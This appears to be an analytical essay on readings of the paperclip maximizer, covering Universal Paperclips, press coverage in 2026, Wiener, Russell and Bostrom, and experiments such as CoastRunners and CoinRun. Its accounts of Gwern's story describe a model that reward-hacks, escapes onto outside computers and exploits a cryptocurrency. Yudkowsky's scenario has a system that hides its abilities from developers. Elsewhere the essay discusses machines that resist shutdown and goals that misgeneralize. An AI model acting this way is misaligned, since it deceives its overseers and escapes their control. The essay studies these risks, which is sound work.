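That blog post was about *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game that Frank Lantz, the director of New York University's Game Center, released on 9 October 2017. He told Wired that he started it to teach himself the programming language JavaScript and expected it to take a weekend, but it took nine months. Within 11 days, 450,000 people had played it, most of them to the end. According to *2017*, an installment of a history of text games, the total reached two million.

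*Universal Paperclips* is a clicker game, a genre in which players press buttons to make a number go up and then buy things that make it go up faster. It opens with a counter at zero and a button marked "Make Paperclip". Each click uses some wire and produces one clip. The player sells the clips, adjusts the price to suit demand, and spends the income on wire, marketing and AutoClippers, which make clips automatically. Money is only a means to making more clips, although the game looks like a business simulation. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* says players have to retrain themselves to maximize paperclips instead of wealth.

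The next resource is trust. According to the Universal Paperclips Wiki, players earn it by reaching production milestones, starting at 2,000 clips, and by completing certain projects. Lifehacker Australia describes it as a reward from the machine's "human handlers". Players exchange it for processors, which let the machine think faster, or memory, which lets it take on larger projects. A cure for male baldness earns 20 units of trust and world peace earns 12. Other projects are less benign, such as one that uses "neuro-resonant frequencies" to influence customers. Later the player gives the machine's supervisors enormous cash gifts and then releases the hypnodrones, which brainwash humanity, according to TV Tropes.

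The game follows the original plot closely, including the machine's delay before acting. The machine builds the hypnodrones but waits to release them, so there is no long war with humanity. Yudkowsky, who played an early version, told Wired that this was what the game got right.

After that, money disappears and the player buys everything with paperclips. Harvester drones collect matter, wire drones turn it into wire, factories turn the wire into clips, and solar farms supply the power. The available matter is about 6 octillion grams, the mass of the Earth. When that runs out, the player launches probes that copy themselves and spread through space. Giving the probes more independence makes them more effective, but some then suffer "value drift" and turn against the mission. On one late screen that *2017* reproduces, 5.9 octillion of 77.6 octillion probes, or about 8%, have drifted. The drifters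 form armies that the player has to fight. The game can end with all the matter in the universe turned into 30 septendecillion paperclips, a 3 followed by 55 zeros.

Writers disagree about who the player is supposed to be. *The Ontology of Incremental Games*, a scholarly article on the genre, describes the player as an AI "tasked with producing paperclips". ShortList's reviewer addresses the player as the owner of a paperclip business, and Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* simply puts the player "in charge". In all three versions, the job is settled before the game begins. The game acts out the bad-instruction reading, because the player gives every order, from the first clip to the last probe, the machinery does exactly as it is told, and the main machine never acquires a new goal.

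Lantz had the arbitrary-goal reading in mind. He told Wired that an addictive game gives players first-hand experience of being "fully compelled by an arbitrary goal", and he connected this with the orthogonality thesis. An early project in the game produces the start of a limerick, and one of the last finishes it with a joke about Hume: "If is follows ought, it'll do what they thought." Lantz has a point about the experience, since people who care nothing for paperclips stayed up late making them. But unlike a real maximizer, players have other goals, and they eventually stop playing.

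Value drift is the closest the game comes to the learned-goal reading, though it happens to the probes. The player is then in the position of the humans, having built capable machines, given them freedom in order to get more out of them, and lost control of some of their goals. Yudkowsky described something similar in the same Wired article. He said the idea was not that a paperclip factory would have the world's most advanced AI, and that as an AI improves, its makers "lose control of what goal it is carrying out". The game's two million players mostly encountered the idea through a button marked "Make Paperclip" rather than through that explanation.

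### A machine that reads about Clippy

The game also helped to merge the paperclip maximizer with Clippy, the cartoon paperclip assistant in Microsoft Office that popped up to offer unwanted help, often with the words "It looks like you're writing a letter." Rock Paper Shotgun's 2017 review, *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI*, has the subheading "Hi! It looks like you're trying to enslave humanity..."

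In March 2022 the writer Gwern Branwen based a short story, *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, on the same joke. Its link has the highest score of the 42 posts in the AI Alignment Forum's list. Gwern set out to use only techniques and effects that machine-learning researchers already knew about. No character in the story asks for paperclips.

A researcher at a large technology company starts an experiment and goes out to the bars. The program, HQU, trains on a wide range of games, texts and web tasks, and earns a numerical reward for doing well. Overnight it becomes much more capable and works out that it is a system in training, and that its reward comes from the kind of software it already knows how to manipulate. It then comes across an old web page about an evil AI called Clippy, which behaves well at first and later turns on people to make paperclips. The company has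 filtered politically sensitive material out of the training data, but not material about paperclips.

HQU learned partly by predicting text, so it is good at playing characters. It notices that Clippy's circumstances resemble its own and assigns a 0.001% probability to being Clippy. While reading a review of a universe-sized game about paperclips, plainly Lantz's, it imagines that Clippy would end up taking over the computers that set its reward, and then the world so that nobody could interfere. The expected reward is so large that even a tiny chance of being Clippy begins to affect HQU's choices. It starts acting a little like Clippy, takes this as evidence that it is Clippy, and raises the probability to 0.1%. Eventually it breaks into a badly written website, copies itself to an outside computer, and pays for more computing power by exploiting a flaw in a cryptocurrency.

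HQU, the machine in this story, only plays the role of a paperclip maximizer. It pursues reward, and it knows that its makers would call its plan reward hacking, meaning that it scores well without doing what the score is supposed to measure. That puts the story closest to the learned-goal reading, although the makers' choice of reward also matters. Gwern also suggests that a machine might learn the role from people's warnings about it, a possibility that Bostrom and Yudkowsky did not raise in 2003. The story illustrates this possibility but is not evidence that it would happen.

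### The press wave of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned after four months and said that the people building AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over. Evan Hubinger, a senior colleague who was first author on the paper that introduced the terms outer and inner misalignment, publicly agreed that the danger was serious. He put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years above 10%. Newspapers then had to explain how an AI could kill everyone, and many used the paperclip maximizer to do it.

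IFLScience's *How A Super-Intelligent AI Designed To Make Paperclips* (2026), published on 12 September, describes the AI in its headline as "designed to make" paperclips, while the line below suggests that some AIs "might just want to make office equipment". About eight hours later, Amprazis (2026) published a Greek version, *Μια υπερ-έξυπνη AI που θέλει απλώς να φτιάχνει συνδετήρες*, whose title also says that the machine just wants to make paperclips. Another Greek article, Gazzetta.gr's *Πώς μια υπερφυής τεχνητή νοημοσύνη, σχεδιασμένη να φτιάχνει συνδετήρες*, describes making paperclips as a legitimate human goal and calls it an order. In Italy, TecnoAndroid's *Intelligenza artificiale* blames "careless" humans and sums up the story as a misunderstanding in which the machine carried out an order to the letter.

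TSN's Ukrainian article *Кінець світу може настати через офісні скріпки*, which credits IFLScience, shows how much a story can change in one retelling. In Bostrom's English wording, which the reference site Know Your Meme quotes, the AI realizes that "it would be much better if there were no humans", because they might switch it off. In the Ukrainian quotation, it realizes that it needs to destroy people. The article also ends by warning readers not to become slaves of a machine that makes office supplies, although the machine in the original has no use for slaves.

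Two commentators used the example while doubting the larger fear. In *How would AI kill all humans?*, written for the Singapore broadcaster CNA, the computer scientist Toby Walsh ranked paperclips the second least likely of five ways AI might kill everyone. He described the scenario as "the perfect execution of improperly specified objectives". In Mark O'Connell's version in The Irish Times, a stationery company instructs the machine to maximize production. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions the paperclips in a single clause, alongside engineered disease and nuclear war. By 7 October the example was familiar enough for Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) to use it to introduce a discussion of thought experiments in general.

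The table compares eight of these versions. "Convergence" here means the writer mentions the machine protecting itself, improving itself or gathering power to help achieve its goal. Using up matter to make paperclips doesn't count, since any factory does that.

| Version | Who sets the goal | Verb | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, 2016, in Innovation Toronto's copy | the machine | "decides" | described |
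| Know Your Meme | unnamed designers | "designed" | named |
| IFLScience, 2026, headline and the line below it | unnamed designers, or the machine | "designed", "want" | no |
| TecnoAndroid, 2026 | careless humans | "assigned" | described |
| TSN, 2026 | whoever sets the task | "received" | in part, as fear of being switched off |
| CNA, 2026 | unnamed designers | "designed" | no |
| Associated Press, 2026, in ABC News's copy | nobody | none | no |
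| The Irish Times, 2026 | a stationery company | "instructed" | no |

This is a small, hand-picked sample. Six of the eight versions come from the same few weeks, and at least one copies another, so the table can't show how common each wording is in the press as a whole. In most of the eight, someone gives the machine its goal, and the goal doesn't emerge from training in any of them.

The verbs imply different things. "Designed" is the most faithful to Bostrom's 2003 paper, because a design can go wrong in ways nobody intended. "Instructed" implies that somebody wanted paperclips and that a better instruction would have prevented the disaster. Walsh's phrase is close to the technical definition of outer misalignment, so it is accurate for the case he describes, but it leaves out inner misalignment.

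Leaving out convergence probably misleads readers more than any choice of verb. Without it, people die only because paperclips need atoms, so the danger seems limited to machines that manufacture things, and a reader would have no reason to worry about a machine that only proves theorems. TecnoAndroid's writer covers this better than several better-known outlets, explaining that the machine would avoid shutdown even without a survival instinct and that different goals lead to similar behavior.

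### Why retellings add an instruction

Part of the explanation is that a story needs someone to start it. A philosophical argument can simply assume a machine whose goal is to make paperclips, but most listeners will ask why it has that goal, and a boss who has run out of them is a quick and funny answer. HackerNoon's *(A story that’s not actually about AI)* opens with a chief executive who finds no paperclips by the printer and shouts to Alice, his head of machine learning, who passes the job to Bob the intern. *AI and the paperclip problem*, the economist Joshua Gans's 2018 summary of Bostrom's thought experiment for other economists, also begins with a person, an unnamed "someone" who programs the AI and switches it on.

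A planned film of *Universal Paperclips* had the same need. The filmmaker Alberto Roldán told The New Yorker that his script would have far more people in it than the game, because a film "has to involve characters who feel like it's their story". He planned to make them very rich technology executives who don't question what has made them rich. A reader quotes him in a comment on *The Unexpected Philosophical Depths of the Clicker Game Universal Paperclips* (Jayson_Virissimo, 2019), a LessWrong post that links to the magazine's article.

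Wish stories are also familiar. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and then he can't eat. The sorcerer's apprentice orders a broom to fetch water and doesn't know how to make it stop. To a listener who recognizes the pattern, the paperclip story seems to be about someone who made a careless wish and got it. Bostrom's 2003 warning about wishes encouraged this reading, and both TSN and Gazzetta.gr end their quotations from him with that warning.

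The choice of paperclips probably contributes to the idea that a company ordered them. Paperclips are dull, as the argument requires, but they are also a cheap commercial product that people associate with offices, factories and customers. Readers would not have imagined a company ordering some meaningless molecular shape.

No experiment has tested these explanations, and a simpler one is that journalists were following Bostrom's book and its factory. That may well explain the wording in The Irish Times, but not Turry's business plan or Bob the intern, which the writers had to invent. The Economist's "decides" and Chen's "just wants" fit the idea that a story needs someone to start it, because the machine takes the first step when no human gives the order. A goal that forms gradually during training is harder to turn into a story, since there may be no moment at which a human or machine chooses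 it. Gwern managed it, but he needed a long story full of technical detail to explain where the goal came from, which other writers do with the word "instructed".

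## The reading that the danger lies in careless instructions

The bad-instruction reading draws on an old and respectable worry that harm will come from whatever people leave out of a machine's goal. Arun introduces the paperclip maximizer this way, as a thought experiment about "poorly specified" AI.

The reading is most convincing when it doesn't assume that the people giving the instructions are foolish. Wladawsky-Berger (2022) quotes on his blog a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. Russell argues that a catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who can't state their preferences completely and correctly. The machine doesn't have to become conscious and invent its own objectives. Probably no one can state their preferences that well, since nobody has managed to write down everything they would mind losing.

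### Wish stories and Wiener's bottle factory

Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* includes several stories similar to those of King Midas and the sorcerer's apprentice. Tithonus receives immortality but not youth, and withers without being able to die. The golem of Prague protects its community so relentlessly that people have to stop it. The essay treats these stories as warnings against hubris, in particular the belief that you can control a powerful force just by describing what you want.

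Genies are a slightly misleading comparison, because many of them twist a wish on purpose. A commenter on *Superintelligence 12*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that an agent can do the same damage without wanting to be contrary, by doing exactly what achieves its goal and ignoring whatever people took for granted. The guide traces the application to AI back to at least the 1947 story *With Folded Hands*.

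In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener used the wish stories to make a point about engineering. He noted that magic in these stories grants wishes literally. In "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs, a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon his son is killed by machinery at work, and the factory gives the father £200 as consolation.

Wiener's industrial example closely resembles the paperclip story. He wrote that if someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory makes a cheap, dull product, and its program sets no limit on production. But the damage ends with the owner's bankruptcy because the factory, unlike the machine that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described 43 years later,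 can't deceive him or seek out raw materials that he hasn't bought.

Another of Wiener's examples has higher stakes. He thought learning machines might well come to control the launch of weapons in a "push-button war". They would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice everything else, including the nation's survival. The instruction in this example isn't silly, since the points look like a reasonable measure of victory, but the machine finds a way to score them without achieving the victory they were meant to measure.

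Wiener thought disaster required both a badly chosen purpose and people who were unable to step in. The sorcerer's apprentice, he noted, might have drowned while looking up the spell to stop the broom, and the operators of a very fast machine may likewise not know when to turn it off until it is too late. In that situation they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

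Wiener also saw dangers that a better purpose would not remove, so he is not purely a source for the bad-instruction reading. Checkers programs of the time could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of learning, and he took this to mean that they had already escaped complete control. He thought complete intelligence and complete subservience were incompatible, and guessed that clever Greek slaves in Rome had often dominated their masters. He returned to the subject in *God & Golem, Inc.*, published in 1964, the last year of his life. The Marginalian (2019) quotes a passage in which he worries about leaving decisions to magic or a machine when people must ask it the right questions in advance.

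### Russell's King Midas problem

*Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) puts the worry in mathematical terms. If a machine's objective depends on only a few of the many variables it can affect, the machine will often push the others to extreme values, which may be very bad if people care about one of them. Russell compares this to the story of Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." The comparison gave the King Midas problem its name.

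Suppose a machine has 100 units of energy to divide between making paperclips and growing food, and each unit of energy produces one unit of either. If its score counts only paperclips, it makes 100 paperclips and no food, because growing food would use energy that could make paperclips. It might leave the color of the factory walls alone, since that doesn't compete with paperclips for anything.

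The obvious repair is to include food in the score, but the result depends on how the designer does it:

- If the score is *p* + 0.01*f*, the machine still grows no food, because moving one unit of energy from paperclips to food loses 1 point and gains 0.01.
- If the score is *p* + 2*f*, it grows only food and makes no paperclips.
- If the score is *p* × *f*, it produces 50 of each.

All three designers remembered food, but only one got both products. A complete list of what people care about would therefore not be enough. The designer would also have to specify how much of one thing to give up for another, which might depend on how much of each there already was.

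Quanta Magazine (2020) reports that programmers who try to write down all the goals and preferences of a robotic car always leave something out. The roboticist Dorsa Sadigh has often been stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped for something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind, because its programmers had told it to avoid contact with moving objects. The podcast makers 80,000 Hours give a more harmful example in their notes on an interview with Russell. YouTube's recommendation system, whose objective was to maximize viewing time, reportedly nudged people towards extreme political views because those views kept them on the site.

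In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell develops his case against what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. In ordinary engineering, people can notice a bad objective and change it. But Russell, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, is concerned that the results may be unpredictable and irreversible when the machine is more intelligent than the people who chose its objective.

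### Bostrom's paperclip factory

Bostrom himself later told the story in the form newspapers now repeat. In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, an AI that manages production in a factory "is given the final goal of maximizing the manufacture of paperclips". Somebody clearly sets the goal in this version, unlike in his 2003 paper, where nobody asked for paperclips. A reader who thinks the story is about a bad instruction can therefore cite Bostrom's best-known book, and shouldn't be accused of repeating a journalist's mistake.

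Bostrom uses the factory to illustrate two ways for a goal to go wrong. In one, which he calls perverse instantiation, a superintelligence satisfies its stated goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who wrote it. For example, a machine told to make people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent smiles. If the programmers then forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it puts electrodes into people's pleasure centers. Another machine, whose goal is to avoid a guilty conscience, removes the part of itself that produces guilt.

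Bostrom uses the term "infrastructure profusion" for an agent turning much of the reachable universe into equipment for pursuing its goal. His clearest example is a machine that consumes the solar system to settle the Riemann hypothesis, because all the harm comes from the computers it builds and none from the answer, which is exactly what mathematicians wanted. The paperclip factory can cause harm through both its equipment and its product, since people would suffer from the factories as well as from the unwanted paperclips.

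The two failures call for different repairs. A better description of the desired result might rule out the frozen smiles. It would not help with the Riemann hypothesis, where the description was already correct and the harm came from how the machine pursued the result. The programmers would also have to say which means were unacceptable, or give the machine goals that made it avoid them.

According to a summary of the chapter, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, even a minor mistake could be catastrophic if the machine had a decisive advantage over everyone else. That advantage is the biggest difference between Bostrom's factory and Wiener's. A weak machine with a badly chosen goal does limited damage and its owner can correct the goal, but Bostrom's machine leaves nobody able to try again.

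### A machine that wants only a million paperclips

The word "maximizing" looks like the obvious culprit, so a natural response is to ask for a limited number instead. Besides the target of 32 paperclips, Bostrom considers several versions of this idea:

- **At least a million.** The machine can't be completely certain that it has made a million, so it keeps making more in case it is wrong.
- **Exactly a million.** It stops making paperclips but keeps checking them, as with the 32, and builds more computers to look for errors in its own reasoning.
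- **Between 999,000 and 1,001,000.** The target is wider, but the machine still can't be completely certain of having hit it.
- **Any plan with a 95% chance of success.** The machine stops searching when it finds a plan that is good enough, but nothing ensures that the plan is modest. The first one it thinks of might be to make success as probable as possible, whatever that takes.

The last version limits the search for a plan, while the others limit the number of paperclips. In those versions, the machine never stops because it has nothing to lose by continuing. A calculation shows how much its behavior depends on having nothing to lose.

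Let success be worth 1 and failure 0. The machine has made its million paperclips but thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that it miscounted. Suppose that each check has a 50% chance of finding a mistake if there is one, and that the machine then corrects it. The first check reduces the chance of failure to one in 2 billion, the next reduces it to one in 4 billion, and so on. Check number *n* raises the chance of success by:

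10⁻⁹ ÷ 2ⁿ

This number soon becomes tiny but never reaches zero. If effort has no downside for the machine, one more check is always better than stopping, even though all the checks together can't add more than one in a billion.

Now suppose that each check loses the machine a fraction of the value of success, which the table lists. The machine continues only while the next check is worth more than that loss.

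| Cost of each check | Checks before the machine stops |
|---|---|
| nothing | it never stops |
| one trillionth | 9 |
| one ten-billionth | 3 |
| one billionth | 0 |

A penalty of one billionth is far too small to discourage the machine from making paperclips, but it prevents the checking altogether. A commenter on *A Little Puzzle about Termination*, a post about a machine with a target of 32 paperclips, suggested something similar by asking whether the machine might find it unpleasant to use up resources. Bostrom also allows for such cases, saying the machine has no reason to stop unless its motivation is of a special kind or its goal includes a penalty for plans with very wide effects. The endless counting is therefore a good argument against setting a careless limit on the goal, but it gives little reason to reject limits in general.

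The cost has to matter to the machine, though. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 12*, one participant objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimizing. That cost falls on the owner, and a machine whose only goal is to have made a million paperclips will ignore it unless an unpaid bill could lead to a power cut before the machine has finished checking.

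A small penalty also does little to restrain the machine while it is still working towards its target. Suppose it estimates a 1% chance that its owners will switch it off before it reaches a million. Preventing this is worth up to 0.01, or ten million times the penalty that stopped the checking. A much larger penalty could deter it, but only if it applied to the right actions, such as disabling the off switch. The designers would need to define those actions well enough that the machine couldn't get the same result in some way they hadn't listed.

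The reading-group guide also suggests giving the machine a short time horizon. A machine whose goal is to have a million paperclips at midnight tonight gains nothing by checking them tomorrow, but it could still do a lot of harm before then.

### Silly goals and imperfect measures

People who hold the bad-instruction reading often treat two claims as one. One is that somebody chose a silly goal. The website Fourmilab's review of *Superintelligence* includes a joke that the visible universe becomes paperclips because the factory manager didn't hire a philosopher to work out the goal's consequences. If that were the whole problem, a more thoughtful manager could solve it.

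The more troubling claim is that any measurable stand-in for what people want will fail if a machine optimizes it strongly enough. Even careful managers have to rely on stand-ins, because a machine can't optimize something nobody has found a way to represent. Wiener's war game and the best-known example from real AI research both illustrate this problem.

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016) describes how OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to get a higher score. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race.

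The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that it hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track. It still scored on average 20% more than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, explains the boat's behavior as a failure of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. Done badly, shaping can change which behavior scores best. One safe method is to assign a number to each position on the course and reward the boat only for changes in that number. A boat that circles back to its starting point then gains nothing overall, whereas in CoastRunners it earned more reward with every lap of the lagoon.

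Most people would have thought it reasonable to use a racing game's score to measure success at racing, and a less capable agent might never have exposed the problem. An agent that could only follow the course would have raised its score by racing better, but this one was able to discover the lagoon, and pursuing the same score led it away from racing.

CoastRunners is only modest evidence about superintelligence. The agent had no plans outside the game and did nothing to protect itself or gather power. One failed measure also does not show that every measure must fail, and OpenAI says that "imperfect but easily measured proxies" often work well. Russell's argument gives a reason to expect failures where something the measure leaves out competes for resources with what it counts, but the claim that all measures fail under enough optimization is an extrapolation.

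Language models provide a more recent case of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. In the experiment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, human feedback made answers more convincing but no more accurate. This is in one way more worrying than the CoastRunners boat, because human feedback was among the remedies OpenAI had proposed for that case. OpenAI suggested that a small amount of it might have stopped the agent from going around in circles. It probably would have, because anyone can see that a boat is going in circles, whereas an evaluator may be unable to tell whether an answer is correct.

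### Why better wording is not a cure

The bad-instruction reading misleads mainly by making better wording look like the solution. One participant in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion proposed the safer request to make 10 paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or otherwise preventing the world from going on as usual. He argued that a machine unable to understand the second half of this request would not understand "make 10 paperclips" either.

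He has a point about understanding, and some current models do cheat on tasks even though they can tell what was meant. But he also admitted that the original goals of a real AI would not be in English. Researchers gave the CoastRunners agent a score, and a more careful instruction about winning the race would have made no difference because the agent couldn't read. OpenAI also considered having the agent imitate human players and training it on many similar games so that it might learn a common-sense idea of what such games are for. Its researchers warned that these methods could go wrong too. For instance, an agent that has learned from many racing games that driving off the road carries only a small penalty might assume the same where the stakes are much higher.

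Russell doesn't think better wording is the answer either. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about the true objective, and he expects them to be more deferential and easier to control as a result. Suppose a machine has a plan that it thinks its owner would probably like. It gives an 80% chance that the plan is worth 10 to her and a 20% chance that it is worth −20, perhaps because it would destroy something she never thought to mention. It can act at once, or it can show her the plan and let her switch it off if she objects:

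- act at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- let her decide: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The machine does better by letting the person switch it off, even though nobody has told it what she forgot to mention. If it were certain the plan was worth 10, it would gain nothing by asking. The benefit also depends on her recognizing a bad plan in time, which Wiener doubted people could do if the machine were fast enough. Most importantly, the machine has to care about what she wants.

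Wish stories assume that the wish will be carried out as stated. The broom fetches water and Midas gets his gold, so the listener thinks about what the wisher should have said. But developers train today's leading AI systems instead of writing goals into them line by line, and even a perfectly specified goal would not help if training produced a system that pursued a different one.

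## The reading that training produces a goal nobody chose

Yudkowsky says the paperclips were always meant to illustrate this kind of failure. In his account, people try to build a superintelligence for some sensible purpose and lose control of the goal it ends up with. The most efficient way to satisfy that unplanned goal happens to be a molecule shaped roughly like a paperclip, though nobody asked for paperclips and there is no paperclip factory.

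### What Yudkowsky says he meant

He gave Wired a short version of this in 2017 and a more exact one in a December 2018 tweet. A chronology compiled by an AI model quotes the tweet as describing an "utter alignment failure" that leaves a superintelligence with a goal that "from our perspective seems randomly-rolled". The goal has causes in the way people built the machine, but it seems random because those causes are too complicated for anyone to have predicted the result.

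Yudkowsky has also described, in a long and deliberately messy passage, how he thinks this could happen. A company trains a research AI, perhaps just to obey orders safely, and it seems to be working. Nobody can read the system's preferences, because they are spread across neural networks that build on one another. The developers fix the misbehavior they notice, which leaves whatever arose in places that are harder to inspect. Eventually the system understands people well enough to predict which answers earn reward and what its makers don't want to hear. From outside, it seems to have finally become well behaved. The developers make it more powerful, and it starts hiding some of its abilities. Somebody suggests slowing down, but rival countries have already stolen an earlier copy of the code. The goal that wins out may have started as something like a reward counter on a chip, and perhaps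 a tiny structure shaped like a paperclip satisfies it best per unit of matter.

He adds that a paperclip maximizer does not come from a paperclip factory, and calls the factory version "a silly idea" and a distortion of his example. The passage describes what might go wrong and is not evidence that it will. Many of its steps could fail. Someone who quoted it approvingly in a later discussion agreed that the paperclip shape was very improbable and only an example.

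On 27 October 2022 he returned to the subject on Twitter, calling the usual understanding of the paperclips "exactly the misunderstanding I'm complaining about" and the lesson people draw from it "false and not valuable". One LessWrong user was so surprised that they wrote about starting to question their own sanity, because Bostrom's book, Rob Miles's stamp video and Wait But Why had all taught the lesson he was rejecting.

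Another user replied that the warning about people giving a machine a dumb goal is useless, but that there is also a useful lesson here, which is that a machine can ruin even a sensible goal by optimizing an imprecise version of it. If Yudkowsky meant to reject both lessons, he went too far. The CoastRunners boat went round in circles because its score was a poor measure of racing, and that is a real problem whatever he had in mind in 2003.

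### How training can produce the wrong goal

Developers train a neural network by setting up a test of its behavior and running an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its score. Because the test measures only behavior, it can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same actions in every training situation. If every door in a training maze is red, for example, a network that has learned to reach doors can score the same as one that has learned to reach red things. The difference may not show until people are already using the system.

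Training is more likely to produce some goals than others, even when they fit the training record equally well. It favors networks that are easy to find, which usually means simpler ones, so it could produce the intended goal if that were the simplest one that fits. The wrong goal is therefore not almost certain just because a huge number of goals would fit any given training record and only a few of them are good. The chance of getting the intended goal depends on how hard it is to learn compared with the others that fit.

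*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why a rival goal may be easier to learn than the intended one. The rival may depend on simpler features of the environment, and progress toward it may come more often. In the paper's example, natural selection favored people who left many descendants, but people mostly care about things like food and love, which used to go along with having descendants and are much easier to pursue from day to day. Yudkowsky also draws on evolution, noting that people who learn what it selected them for don't usually reorganize their lives around it. He expects that a superintelligence could likewise know what its makers wanted without wanting it too.

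### The coin at the end of the level

The coin experiment in the International AI Safety Report comes from the same paper, which appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2022. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The levels varied, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a route.

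The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, whereas a confused agent would have fallen into pits or got stuck. But it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels but the goal they intended did not.

The coin probably still had some influence on the agent. The researchers calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it, and the real agent missed it less often.

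A second test suggested that two parts of the agent had learned different goals. Agents of this type have a critic, which estimates how good each situation is, and an actor, which chooses moves and learns from the critic's estimates. Across 950 images, the presence of the coin made no real difference to the critic's estimates, but being at the end of the level raised them a lot. The critic seemed to have learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had shared the critic's goal, it would have stopped there, but it walked through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

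The reward was for the coin, the critic assigned high value to the wall, and the actor just moved right. Nobody chose the critic's goal or the actor's, and the actor's was two steps away from what the researchers wanted. This is probably where the experiment most resembles Yudkowsky's story, in which the final goal has passed through several stages that nobody inspected.

The same team found other versions of the problem. They trained one agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Another agent earned reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes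 it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

The chest agent is closest in spirit to the paperclip maximizer, since it hoards something that was useful only as a means. A better instruction would not have helped, because the researchers rewarded it for opening chests, which was exactly what they wanted it to do.

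The yellow gem is a less clear case. Every target in training was a yellow line, so the training reward did not specify whether color or shape mattered. Langosco and colleagues call choosing the gem a failure only if the agent was meant to collect lines. A critic could fairly say that the researchers had left their goal incomplete, which sounds like outer misalignment again. Inner and outer misalignment are easy to tell apart when the reward still applies in the new situation, as it did with the coin, but much harder when the people who wrote the reward never considered that situation.

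### How easily the coin problem goes away

These failures were fairly easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agent did much better at test time. In a training set of 100,000 levels, that would mean 2,000 levels where going right was different from getting the coin, which was apparently enough for the agent to learn the difference. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent also learned to follow the coin anywhere if the coin's position in training varied only within the last fifth of the level.

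*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper about the same game, describes an agent that generalized correctly even though the coin was always on the right in its original training. The agent kept learning on levels with the coin elsewhere, but it received no information about reward there. The result is encouraging because it suggests that a system might work out an ambiguous goal without anyone labelling the answers, although this agent still needed to see the new levels first.

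Someone worried about superintelligence can reply that all three groups knew which two goals to separate, and could put the coin and the end of the level in different places. When a system is trained on much of what people have written and then on thousands of different tasks, nobody has a list of the goals it might have learned instead. Some differences might also be impossible to test safely. A system that behaves well only while people can correct it may not reveal this until they no longer can, and nobody can include a real instance of that situation in training.

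The maze experiments give this reply some support. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right of the maze, instead of always in the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. More varied training helped, but the wrong goal lasted longer than the researchers expected.

CoinRun also lacks much of what the paperclip story needs. Langosco and colleagues say they did not show an agent searching internally for ways to achieve a learned goal, which is what Hubinger and colleagues meant by inner misalignment in the stricter sense. They call their agents goal-directed because assuming the agents pursue some goal predicts their movements better than assuming they follow arbitrary rules. In a small grid world where they could calculate this properly, the method gave a 99.99% probability of goal-directedness to an agent that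 headed for the old target, and 7% to one that got stuck. This is a useful test of behavior, but an agent can pass it without making any plans about the world.

CoinRun is good evidence that training with a correct reward can produce the wrong goal. But the agent learned to "go right", and anyone who watched it for a minute could guess that and why. So the result isn't evidence that the wrong goal would be unrecognizable, or that satisfying it would leave nothing people value, as maximizing paperclips would.

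### Why the paperclips would be tiny

Yudkowsky's paperclips are molecular in size because he thinks many goals would score one point for each object of some kind. A machine with such a goal would get the most points from a limited amount of material by making each object as small as it can be while still counting. He compares this to buying a cookie for a dollar instead of a hundred thousand dollars, because you can then afford more of what you want.

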